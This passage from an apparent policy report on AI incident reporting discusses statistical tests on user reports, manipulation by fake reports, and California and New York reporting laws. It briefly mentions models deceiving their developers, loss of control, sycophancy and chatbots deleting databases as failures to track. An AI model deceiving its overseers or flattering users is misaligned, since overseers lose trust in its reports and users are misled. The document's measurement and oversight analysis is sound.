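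Coordinated reports could mislead the test too. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 100 of 1,000 reports. With *β* = 1.75, about 91 fake reports in the group's name would push its share past the 17.5% threshold, though the test would need somewhat more to reach its required confidence level. Fake reports could also hide a real problem. If the group had sent 200 of the 1,000 reports, 143 fake ones from other groups would bring its share below the threshold. An administrator could make faking reports harder by requiring each one to include a real conversation and by checking a random sample.

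Even honest reports wouldn't normally yield an error rate. The test compares groups, so if a chatbot gave everyone wrong drug doses equally often, no group would stand out. Dai, Gradu and colleagues do give a formula for the lowest failure rate consistent with a flagged group's reports:

failure rate ≥ (*β* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

*T* is how often group members who experienced a failure report it, as a multiple of the average reporting rate among all users. *F* is the same multiple for group members who experienced no failure. With *β* = 1.5 and *F* = 1, the minimum failure rate is 50% if *T* is 2 but 10% if *T* is 6. The administrator can't tell from the reports alone which value of *T* is right. For a chatbot, the administrator would also need to know each group's share of users, which often only the developer knows.

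### What California and New York require

Three US state laws require companies to report incidents or related counts. Their status in December 2026 is as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since January 2026; first annual reports due on 1 July 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful models | Large developers of such models | Operators of companion chatbots |
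| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Similar incidents | Number of referrals to crisis services in the previous year, and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | Once a year |
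| What the public sees | Anonymised totals in an annual state report, from 2027 | An annual report from the new office | The reported data, on the office's website |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a very high threshold for reporting incidents. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents as injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A wrong medical answer or a flattering reply would not count, and a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot probably wouldn't either. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Mengesha and colleagues consider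 both laws even narrower than the EU's rules on serious incidents.

SB 243 deals more with ordinary use, since it covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include some general assistants. But the number of crisis referrals that companies report is another count without a denominator. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals. One had 11,000 conversations that called for a referral and missed 1,000 of them, while the other had 50,000 and missed 40,000. The state's website would show the same number for both. A company could also raise its count by showing a helpline number whenever someone mentioned feeling sad.

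California could make the figure much more informative by also requiring the total number of conversations and a live-traffic error rate. That rate would be the share of conversations that needed a referral and didn't get one, estimated by grading a random sample.

### Combining reports with rates

Incident reports can't replace error rates for common failures such as false statements and sycophancy, because most of these go unreported and nobody knows how many there are. Reports are still necessary for deaths, deleted databases and entirely new kinds of failure, because investigators need to know what happened and a developer may not yet have a grader that would recognise the problem.

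User reports could help a developer decide which failures to start measuring, and grading a random sample of traffic would let it estimate what share of failures users report. If a chatbot handled a billion turns a week and failed in 5 of every 100,000, it would fail about 50,000 times a week, and 500 user reports would cover 1% of those failures. If reports later rose to 1,000 a week, the developer would have reason to grade a new sample to find out whether failures had doubled or users had become more willing to report them.

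The longer version of Wei and Heim (2025) cites a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the regulator's database, so safety officials can treat that count as nearly complete. No AI incident database has a comparable figure, and developers are in the best position to estimate one for failures in private conversations.
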